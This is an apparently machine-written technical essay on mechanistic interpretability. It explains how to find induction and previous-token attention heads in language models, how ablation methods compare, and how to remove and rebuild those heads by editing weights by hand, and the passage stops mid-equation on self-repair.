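# Rebuilding an ablated attention-head circuit by editing weights by hand

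## What ablating and rebuilding an attention head is meant to test

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, small units that move information from one place in a text to another, and researchers often conclude that a certain group of heads runs a certain algorithm. One way to test such a claim is to rebuild the heads. A researcher removes them from a trained model and measures how much worse it predicts text, then writes new weights by hand that carry out the supposed algorithm, installs them in place of the old ones, and measures again.

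The idea has a precedent in vision. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) hand-crafted a network whose curve-detecting neurons approximate those of a trained image model. No published experiment appears to go through every step in a trained language model. Most published tests overwrite part of a head's computation while the model runs and leave its weights alone, which substantially changes what they prove.

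### How a transformer moves information

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts at each position which token comes next. It first turns each token into a vector of numbers, called the embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through a linear map and add their results back. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these logits into probabilities. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to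 the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

A layer contains several attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads carry information between positions. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out:

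x_ℓ = x_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x_0 is the embedding, and each Attn_k is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Deleting a head removes one term from that sum and changes the input to every later layer, so the later terms change too.

Now take a single head, and write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies x_i by three trained matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d_head, the length of these vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

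A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_head) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_head), over positions m up to i

Three positions with scores of 4, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. If the first score is 1 instead of 4, the weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Anyone writing a head by hand therefore has to get the size of the scores right as well as their order. The full table of weights, A, is the head's attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the residual stream.

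Elhage and colleagues multiply the four matrices together in pairs, which makes the head much easier to reason about:

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

(They drop the constant √d_head, which Barez and colleagues keep.) The first product is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. The two are separable, so one can record a head's attention pattern, freeze it, and study what the OV circuit does.

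In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, d_head is typically 64 and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each product is therefore a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream. A head's weights affect the model's output only through these products. Doubling W_V and halving W_O, for example, leaves their product unchanged, so a rebuilt head can replace the original perfectly even if its individual weights are different.

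### Composition and the induction circuit

First-layer heads read little besides the tokens and their positions. A head in a later layer also reads the output of earlier heads, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. They distinguish three kinds by where that output enters the later head. Q-composition and K-composition act through the queries and keys and change where the head attends, while V-composition acts through the values and changes what information the head moves.

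The best-known product of composition is the induction circuit, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose a text mentions Mr. Dursley, whose surname one common tokeniser splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and some sentences later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The right continuation is "ley", which two heads can find together.

At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and copies the identity of "urs" into the residual stream. The stream at that position now encodes both the current token, "ley", and the previous token, "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. That query matches the key at the first "ley", because the key comes from what the previous-token head wrote there. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit copies that token's identity to the current position, which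 raises the logit for "ley".

In symbols, if the previous-token head puts all its weight one position back, the induction head's score between positions i and j contains the term

x_iᵀ · W_QK(induction) · W_OV(previous) · x_(j−1)

The two matrices in the middle must give a high score when the token at i matches the token at j−1 and a low score otherwise. This is K-composition, which is why the circuit needs two layers. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in these small models attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

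The rule works for any A and B, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where familiarity with ordinary text is no help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). This definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so a head can pass both tests and still build its queries and keys in a way the two-head account doesn't describe. A correction that Elhage and colleagues later added to their paper suggests that some heads do. After fixing a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads in their example model also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens and not just the previous one.

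### What removal shows and what a rebuild adds

When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads of small models, in-context learning (the fall in loss as a model gets further into a text) decreased greatly. This shows that the heads matter, at least in those models, but not what they compute. Ablating a head that matches on the last two tokens would reduce in-context learning by much the same amount as ablating one that matches on only the last one.

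Ablation (removing a component's contribution) is an imperfect measure even of importance, because later components partly make up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families and sizes when they ablated individual heads. The repair was incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the head's original effect. The damage after ablation can therefore understate how much a head was contributing.

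A rebuild starts from a specification, a written statement of where the head should attend and what it should write. The researcher derives the new weights from the specification alone. If the loss then comes back down, the specified algorithm is sufficient to do the head's job in that model, on the kind of text tested. "Sufficient" more commonly means that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, rather than that a description is enough to replace the components. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a sufficiency score by keeping a set of components, neutralising everything outside it, and checking how much of the behaviour survives.

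A successful rebuild does not show that the description it was based on is the only one that fits. For example, "attend to the most recent earlier copy" and "spread attention over all earlier copies" are different rules, but they give identical results on texts with a single earlier copy, so a rebuild tested only on such texts could not distinguish them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the corresponding point about interventions on activations, which can identify one sufficient way to control a behaviour while other pathways may work equally well.

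A failed rebuild is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a low test score alone doesn't identify the cause. The specification may be wrong, or it may be right but badly written into the weights, with attention scores that are too small or an output direction that no later layer uses.

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time, which is a further complication for circuits of more than one head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, argue that such measurements generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same if an upstream head changed. A rebuild does change the upstream head, so the contribution an induction head makes alongside the trained previous-token head may not be the same alongside a hand-written one, though it may sometimes be close enough. On one edge of a known circuit in GPT-2 small,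 an early OpenAI model, Kadu and colleagues changed the upstream head, and the downstream head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat that result as exploratory.

### Four ways of putting function back

"Restored performance" can refer to the result of at least four operations. Three of them can be ranked by how much of the head's computation the researcher must supply. In retraining, the last one below, an optimiser supplies that computation instead.

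Restoring a head's own saved activation requires no theory of what the head does. The researcher runs the intact model, stores the head's output, and inserts it into a run where that output is missing or wrong. If the text is the same and nothing else is ablated, this must return the original loss exactly, so it is useful mainly as a check on the code. The test becomes informative when the two runs use different prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the term denoising for copying an activation from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and checking whether the correct behaviour returns.

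An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the limits of restoring activations. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", even though the circuit needs the early head, because the saved activation already includes the information that head copied. A restored activation can show that the information passing through a component at that point is enough for the behaviour, but not how the component computed it.

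In pattern substitution, the researcher supplies a program that computes where a head attends. The program's output replaces the trained attention pattern during the run, while the value and output weights stay as trained. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used Python programs that a language model had written after seeing examples of each head's attention. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16% on average.

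A good score on this test supports the QK half of an explanation but leaves the OV half untested. The test also doesn't check where the head gets its information. A program that replaces an induction head can find the earlier copy of A by searching the text directly, without a previous-token head, so it would work even if the two-head account were false. A small drop in performance can also mean only that the heads did little. In TinyLlama-1.1B, one of the three models, Hayes and colleagues found that deleting the heads outright worked as well as replacing their patterns until about a quarter of them were gone.

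A weight rebuild requires both halves to be written as actual numbers in W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The new queries and keys have to work on the residual stream as the trained model produces it, and the new output has to be written where later layers can use it. The model then runs without a separate program computing anything for it. This is the most demanding of the four tests of an explanation, because every part of the head's behaviour has to come from the specification. Passing it still doesn't show that the original head worked the same way.

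Retraining means resetting the ablated head and using gradient descent on text to find new weights for it while the rest of the model stays fixed. If the rest of the model trains too, the function may return somewhere else. If the loss recovers, a head of that size in that place can do the job, which makes retraining a useful benchmark for a hand-written replacement. But retraining can't confirm an explanation, because the researcher doesn't specify the algorithm and the new head may have learned something nobody has described. The same problem arises when a hand-written head is trained afterwards, since its score no longer depends only on the specification.

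### The recovery fraction

To compare repairs, researchers express the result as a share of the damage:

recovery fraction = (ablated loss − repaired loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The value is zero if the repair closed none of the gap and one if it closed all of it, though it can fall outside that range. The "loss recovery" of Barez and colleagues is the same quantity, with the signs of both the numerator and denominator reversed.

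An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, has figures from a two-layer model without MLPs. On tokens where induction tends to help, the original loss was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213, a gap of 0.053. The experimenters then let the real text back in only along the routes that the textbook account names: token embeddings into the queries and values, the previous-token head into the keys. That restored 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.1945:

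(0.213 − 0.1945) / (0.213 − 0.160) = 0.0185 / 0.053 ≈ 0.35

The parts of the account did better when tested separately. Restricting only the values to their supposed source kept 90% of the gap closed, restricting only the keys kept 79% closed, and restricting only the queries kept 51% closed. A fuller account, in which queries and keys draw on the last three positions and on several more first-layer heads, reached 86% with all the restrictions applied at once.

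All of these swaps were made at run time and left the trained weights unchanged, so they measure which inputs the existing heads depend on. Weights rebuilt from the same textbook account could score lower than 35%. They could also quite possibly score higher, because a researcher could fit the new matrices to exactly the inputs the account names, while training had fitted the old ones to a richer mix.

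## Finding the heads that carry out the task

A rebuild needs a list of heads to replace and an account of what each one does. Researchers usually choose a task and a control prompt, score every head by where it attends, test the high scorers causally, and then read the weights to see how the heads connect. They need the later steps because ranking heads by attention alone includes some wrong heads and misses some right ones.

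### The task and its control

The task should depend on the supposed algorithm and as little else as possible. For induction, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in the form "filler, A, B, filler, A", where A and B are random tokens and the correct next token is B.

A control prompt changes only the fact the algorithm uses. Suppose the task prompt is "A B … C D … A", with answer B. Swapping the first A with C gives the control "C B … A D … A", with answer D. Both prompts contain the same tokens and end on the same one, so a general tendency to repeat words from the context can't explain different answers. The researcher measures the logit of B minus the logit of D, which should be positive on the task prompt and negative on the control.

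### Scoring heads by where they attend

The standard score for induction heads uses a sequence of n random tokens, repeated once. At position i in the second copy, the current token last occurred at position i−n, so the token that followed it is at i−n+1. The prefix-matching score is the attention a head gives to that position:

prefix-matching score = average of A_(i, i−n+1), over positions i in the second copy

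A head that always attends to the right position scores 1. Averaging the attention to position i−1 instead gives a previous-token score. Averaging the attention to position i−n gives a score for duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token itself.

How the random tokens are drawn affects the heads' scores. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) scored heads in three small models that predict text one character at a time. When the characters were drawn uniformly, two of the models had no head that reached the threshold of 0.3. When they were drawn at their frequencies in the training text, each model had exactly one head above it.

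Xu uses a ratio called selectivity, which compares a head's attention to the target with a uniform baseline. The formula divides by 1/(T−k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets, so selectivity can't exceed 255 for one target in 256 tokens. Some reported values run into the millions, so the calculation presumably divided by the attention measured at the other positions instead. Under either calculation, a head can meet Xu's threshold of 50 for an induction head with only about a sixth to a fifth of its attention on the target.

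Where a head attends is also weak evidence of what it contributes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the model's predictions, and others in which the heads with the highest attention weights were not the most important. One reason is that heads often attend to a default token when nothing matches, and that token's value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which better indicates how much information the head moves.

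### Testing the candidates

Activation patching tests whether a head carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. As in denoising, the researcher copies the head's output from the task prompt into a run on the control prompt. The result goes on a scale from no effect to full restoration:

patching score = (patched − control) / (task − control)

Each term is the logit difference between B and D. If that difference is 3 on the task prompt, −3 on the control and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5.

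An idealised two-head induction circuit shows how to read these scores. On the control prompt, the previous-token head writes "C" at the position of B and "A" at the position of D. Patching its output at B alone leaves "A" at both positions, so the induction head splits its attention between them and the score is about 0.5. Patching both positions raises the score to 1, but so does patching only the induction head's output at the final position. Patching scores therefore don't divide the effect between heads, and adding them up along a chain counts the same information more than once.

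If two heads do the same job, removing either one may do little damage, as Kadem and Zheng point out, while removing both does a lot. Researchers therefore test candidate heads together as well as one at a time.

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head pushes the prediction by itself, without passing through later layers. The head's output is a vector in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns that vector into logits:

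direct effect on token t = u_t · Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

Here u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. The final layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, so researchers usually hold its scale fixed at the value from the original run. An induction head should have a large positive direct effect on B. A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect because only the induction head uses its output, but the circuit fails without it. Attribution finds the last heads in a chain, but researchers need patching to find the heads that feed them.

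### Searching a whole model

Xu combined scoring and group removal in a three-step procedure. The first step ranks heads without reference to any task. It collects a head's output at one position across all the test sequences, measures how many independent directions those outputs span, and sums this number over training. The outputs span many directions if the head responds to the content of the text, but only about one if it writes the same thing every time.

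This ranking was a poor guide to induction in larger models. Of the 11 heads in Pythia 410M with induction selectivity of at least 50, only three were in the ranking's top 30. The second step, which checks every head's attention for the relevant pattern, found the other eight. A researcher who has only the finished model loses little by starting with the second step.

The third step removes the selected heads together and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. Xu applied it to three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The previous-token circuits had eight or nine heads at a selectivity of at least 100, and the induction circuits had three or four.

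| Model | Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Accuracy, intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 8 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 9 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 8 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing either group nearly eliminated correct completions, as the two-head account predicts. But the intact models completed only 1% to 5% of these sequences correctly, so accuracy had little room to fall. In OLMoE, removing random heads instead lowered accuracy by 3.5 of the 4.8 points. Xu reports the same control figures for both groups even though the groups differ in size, so the previous-token result appears to lack its own control.

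The random controls were also unstable. Xu repeated one control, for a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, with eight new random draws, and accuracy after removal ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Some random removals made the model several times more accurate at the task. The best evidence that the induction heads matter comes from ordinary web text, where removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

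The size of the circuit depends on the induction threshold used to select heads. In Pythia 1B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 doubles the circuit to six heads. Lowering it to 10 gives 11 heads, and ablating them reduces accuracy to zero. A high threshold leaves trained heads in the model that do part of the task, and their effect may be wrongly attributed to the replacement. Lowering the threshold reduces this risk but adds heads with other functions, which the replacement would then also have to perform.

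Researchers also can't reuse one model's list of heads for another model. Xu trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, and the procedure identified a different set of heads for the same retrieval task in each.

### Reading connections from the weights

Attention scores also don't show which previous-token head feeds which induction head. In OLMo 1B, the most selective previous-token head is in layer 11, and the two sharpest induction heads are in layers 2 and 4. The layer 11 head can't feed them because information only flows to later layers, but weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 could.

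The composition score of Elhage and colleagues addresses this by multiplying the matrix through which the earlier head writes by the matrix through which the later head reads. For K-composition, where the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, it is

C_K = ‖W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing W_QK(later) with its transpose gives the Q-composition score, and replacing it with W_OV(later) gives the V-composition score. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly.

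The size of the score C is easy to misread. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that for randomly oriented heads the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d = 768, so the chance level of C is about 0.036. Heads often cannot reach the maximum score of 1 either. If one head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and another reads equally from the same 64, C² is 1/64 and C is only 0.125, even though the heads fit together perfectly.

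Wang computed such scores for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, including MLP neurons and the embedding matrices. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs, and the full map took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from chance, with some strongly coupled and others overlapping less than chance would predict. Testing against chance therefore rules out few pairs, and a researcher has to look at the strongest ones. These included the known induction circuits, although the search used no information about behaviour.

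Wang also grouped heads into communities by their couplings. One community contained all five known induction heads, along with two heads from a different circuit that copies names, and removing it eliminated 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. This confirms that the grouping reflects real structure in the model, but a community that mixes circuits is too coarse a unit to rebuild. By pooling the couplings of all heads, Wang found a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream whose deletion removed 82% to 96% of induction ability in six models. This subspace may be more useful for placing new weights, because a hand-written head that doesn't use those two directions could have the right attention pattern and still fail.

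A high composition score shows that the weights allow one head to influence another, but not that this happens on real text. The earlier head may rarely write in the shared directions, or may attend to the wrong positions when it does. The score also stays the same if one of the matrices is multiplied by −1, even though this turns a head that attends to matching tokens into one that avoids them.

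Elhage and colleagues get at the content of the connection by including the embedding matrix W_E:

M = W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous) W_E

Each entry of M is the contribution to the attention score when the current token is a and the token before the attended position is b. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarises it by its eigenvalues, which should be mostly positive if tokens tend to match themselves. The paper applies the same test to W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, to check that the head copies. All the induction heads in its two-layer model scored near the maximum on both tests. These scores are good evidence of matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens for themselves.

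Many recent models need one more adjustment because they encode position by rotating queries and keys, so no single QK matrix applies at every distance. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) moves the rotation into the token vectors, which leaves one matrix per head to analyse.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Franco and colleagues found that a model's circuit can vary with the prompt, whereas the work described so far treats it as fixed. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head attending to one token and identifies the earlier outputs that caused it to do so. It splits the head's QK matrix into directions and the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method removes the most influential candidates one by one until the attention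 weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the search for each head that supplied a signal. This needs only one run of the model.

The researchers applied the method to prompts such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom wrote to", where the answer is the name that appears once. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, a circuit's cluster depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia 160M it depended on smaller changes of wording. The same heads often appeared in several clusters but received different signals in each. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the model again reused components, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

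A description drawn from one template may therefore cover only one of the ways the head decides where to attend. In that case, a single replacement head built from it would work on that template but fail on a rewording that the original handled. The finding may matter less for induction on random tokens, which leaves less room for cues from wording and was not among the three tasks Franco and colleagues traced. It is still a good reason to collect examples from varied text before settling on a rule.

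### Language models as readers of weights

In late 2026, researchers gave part of this search to language models. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a range of tasks involving reading and editing weights. One task used three character-level language models with about 7 million parameters each. Astra was given only the four middle blocks, without the embedding and unembedding that link the weights to characters. Maier (2026), reviewing the evidence in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra's lists of copying heads exactly matched the measured ones in all three models.

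Kundu repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained models of the same kind, one each for Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Each model had 24 heads in four layers, and one head in each model was an induction head by the 0.3 threshold. Claude could use Python to compute anything from the weights but could not run the network on any input. It named the measured induction head in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

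Its lists were often too long, though. For the Japanese model it listed only the right head all five times, but for the Python model it listed four of the six heads in the last layer each time. A random choice of four heads from that layer would include the right one two times in three. The ranking is more impressive than the hit rate, since those four heads scored highest in the whole model.

Claude did worse on the other half of the circuit. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, which is in layer 2, because it had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0. A rebuild based on its list would have left that trained head active alongside the hand-written ones.

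Both models worked much as a human researcher would. Without any hint to do so, Claude multiplied out the QK and OV circuits, examined their eigenvalues and compared composition scores with those of random matrices. Maier reports that Astra also used the method Elhage and colleagues had published. Astra wrote Python code for this experiment, according to honnibal (2026) in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, rather than finding the heads by looking over printed numbers. These results show that language models can automate the search for a kind of head that the literature already describes. They don't show whether the models could work out an unfamiliar algorithm from the weights, which is probably much harder.

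### Writing the specification

The search should end in a specification of each head that is precise enough for someone else to write the weights from it. "This is an induction head" is far too vague. For the textbook circuit, a usable version might look like this:

| | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to | Position i−1 | Every position j where token j−1 is the same as token i |
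| Query uses | The current position | The identity of the current token |
| Key uses | The position of each earlier token | The identity of token j−1, as written by the previous-token head |
| Amount of attention | The average measured on ordinary text | The same, with a rule for dividing it among several matches |
| Writes | The identity of token i−1, in directions the induction head's keys read | A vector that raises the logit of token j |
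| If the rule finds nothing | At the first position, attends to itself | Attends to the first token and writes almost nothing |
| Used by | The induction heads, listed by layer and number | The final logits |

Real heads are messier than this, and a specification often leaves out some of the following:

- What the head does with the first position. A head with nothing to find still has to attend somewhere. In Pythia 1B, 54% of heads have the first token as their main target by Xu's measure, and in OLMo 1B the figure is 78%.
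- Approximate matches. Induction heads also continue sequences that repeat only roughly. A tokeniser may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token and "Ralph" without it as "R" and "alph", so a rule that demands identical tokens would miss the repetition.
- Attention to neighbouring positions. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues studied also attends, more weakly, to the current token and the one two places back, and later heads may use what it brings from there.
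- Secondary roles. One head in Pythia 410M mainly attends to the first token, with a selectivity of 287, but also has an induction selectivity of 124. Removing it alone halved the model's induction accuracy. A researcher who filed it under its main role would have left it out of the circuit.
- The size of the output. Later layers respond to how strongly a head writes as well as to the direction, so the specification should record the typical length of the vector for matches and for non-matches.

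Before changing any weights, a researcher can check much of the specification by using it to predict the head's attention on text that wasn't used to write it, then comparing the prediction with the recorded pattern. If the two disagree at, say, a fifth of the positions, the cause is much easier to find at this stage than after a failed rebuild.

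## Removing the heads and measuring the damage

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another value, which may be zero. The choice of value can change the measured damage severalfold, and therefore how much performance the rebuilt head has to recover.

### What to put in the head's place

Write h(x) for the head's output at one position of a text x. An ablation replaces it with a value that doesn't depend on x. Researchers mostly use these four:

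| Ablation | Value that replaces h(x) | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the head |
| Mean | μ = average of h(x′) over reference texts x′ | The constant part of the head's output |
| Resample | h(x′), for one text x′ drawn at random | An output of realistic size, but about the wrong text |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a with the lowest average loss when h(x) = a | Whichever constant does the least harm |

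Suppose a head writes (5, 1) on half of all texts and (5, −1) on the other half. Only the second number carries information about the text. Mean ablation replaces both outputs with their average, (5, 0), which removes only that information. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which later layers received on every text during training and may rely on. Zero is therefore an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

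A head's mean output depends on the reference texts. If they all follow the task's template, the mean keeps whatever the template makes the head output. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) instead used means from 500 long samples of general English sentences.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways a replacement value does harm. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the text as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. All four ablations delete the same information, so any difference between them comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation can't do worse than the others, because zero and the mean are constants, and the loss under resampling is an average over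 many constants, none of which gives a lower loss than the optimal one.

On a task where GPT-2 small fills in a name, the optimal-ablation gap for the median component was 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resample-ablation gap and 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap. By this reasoning, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component had nothing to do with the information it carried. The drawback is that researchers have to find the constant by gradient descent, so they should fit it on one set of texts and measure the damage on another.

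### Removing a head by editing its weights

Most ablation studies intercept the head's output while the model runs. Rebuilding the circuit by hand means editing the weights anyway, so it makes sense to remove the head there too. A layer's output matrix has one block for each head, that head's W_O. Setting the block to zero makes W_OV zero, so the head writes nothing wherever it attends. The logits should match those from run-time zero ablation up to rounding error, so the researcher can compare the two to check that the right block was edited.

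For mean or optimal ablation, the researcher also adds the constant to the layer's output bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds at every position. GPT-2 has this bias, but Llama models don't, so they need an extra parameter to hold the constant. Setting every entry in the weight matrix to the matrix's average is not a substitute for adding the constant. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), this method gave nearly the same results as zeroing the weights, because the average weight is tiny.

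Zeroing the query and key matrices has a quite different effect. All the attention scores become zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. Counting positions from 0, this gives

A_ij = 1/(i+1), for every j up to i

output_i = W_OV (x_0 + … + x_i) / (i+1)

The head still produces output, but that output is now based on an average over all tokens so far. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates heads by imposing the same uniform pattern at run time.

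At the end of a 256-token text, an induction head in this state gives each token about 0.4% of its attention. This slightly raises the logits of all the earlier tokens, including the correct one, which hides some of the damage. The head also writes this average at positions where it would normally have attended to the first token and written almost nothing, which adds damage unrelated to losing the algorithm.

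Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ablated heads this way in two small models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. The heads attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". They either zeroed W_Q and W_K or reset them to the values they had after the first training step, when the heads had learned almost nothing. They scored each model by how much of the variation in human judgements of word meaning its representations explained. In the 14M model, where the intact score ended at 0.15, zeroing lowered the score by 0.03 more than the same edit to control heads did, and resetting lowered it by 0.05 more.

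Some models complicate these edits. Pythia adds biases to its queries and keys, so zeroing the matrices alone may not make the scores equal. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so zeroing those damages every head in the group. Each head still has its own query matrix and output block.

Zeroing the output block is the better choice if the head will be rebuilt later. It removes the trained head's entire output, so none of it can count towards the repair. If only the queries and keys are zeroed, the trained OV circuit stays in the model, and a repair tests only the specification's account of where the head attends.

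Zeroing a head also removes its mean output, μ, so a rebuild may get credit just for restoring that constant. Suppose the loss is 3.00 in the intact model, 3.30 after zeroing and 3.10 after mean ablation. A "rebuilt" head that writes μ on every text would close two-thirds of the zero-ablation gap without running any algorithm. A real rebuild with a loss of 3.05 would score 83% against the zero baseline but only 50% against the mean baseline. The mean-ablated loss is the fairer baseline for testing the specification, and a researcher can use it even after zeroing the block to make room for new weights.

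### A circuit that disappeared under mean ablation

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, shows how much the choice can change a conclusion. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into thousands of features, on the output of layer 12. One feature responded strongly to sequences of the form A B … A, and the experimenter wanted to know which of the layer's heads activated it.

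Head 3's effect on the feature depended on the type of ablation. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zero-ablating head 6, which mattered most for the model's accuracy on these sequences, changed it by only 12%. These results suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. But mean-ablating head 3 raised the activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

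The two edits to head 3 differ only in the constant μ, so the 57% drop came from losing the head's average output, not the information it took from the text. A researcher who trusted the zero-ablation result would have written a specification for the wrong head, and a replacement that output only a constant would have seemed to repair the damage.

These effect sizes come from a single run on one layer, and the two methods sometimes agree. When the experimenter ablated head 6, another feature fell by about 30% under both. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing Llama-3.1-8B's five most important heads for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reduced the score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

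The choice of ablation method may matter more when researchers ablate almost everything. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other when the experimenters removed a set of components. When they kept only those components and replaced the rest, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values.

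### Self-repair and backup heads

Even a well-chosen ablation leaves the problem of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda measured as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

A 2024 study resampled one head at a time in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of the model's training data, and looked for what repaired the damage. Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its own size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is only a rough guide. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's output and cancelled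 less once the head was removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling is the general explanation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, the contribution of a later component r to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

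E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

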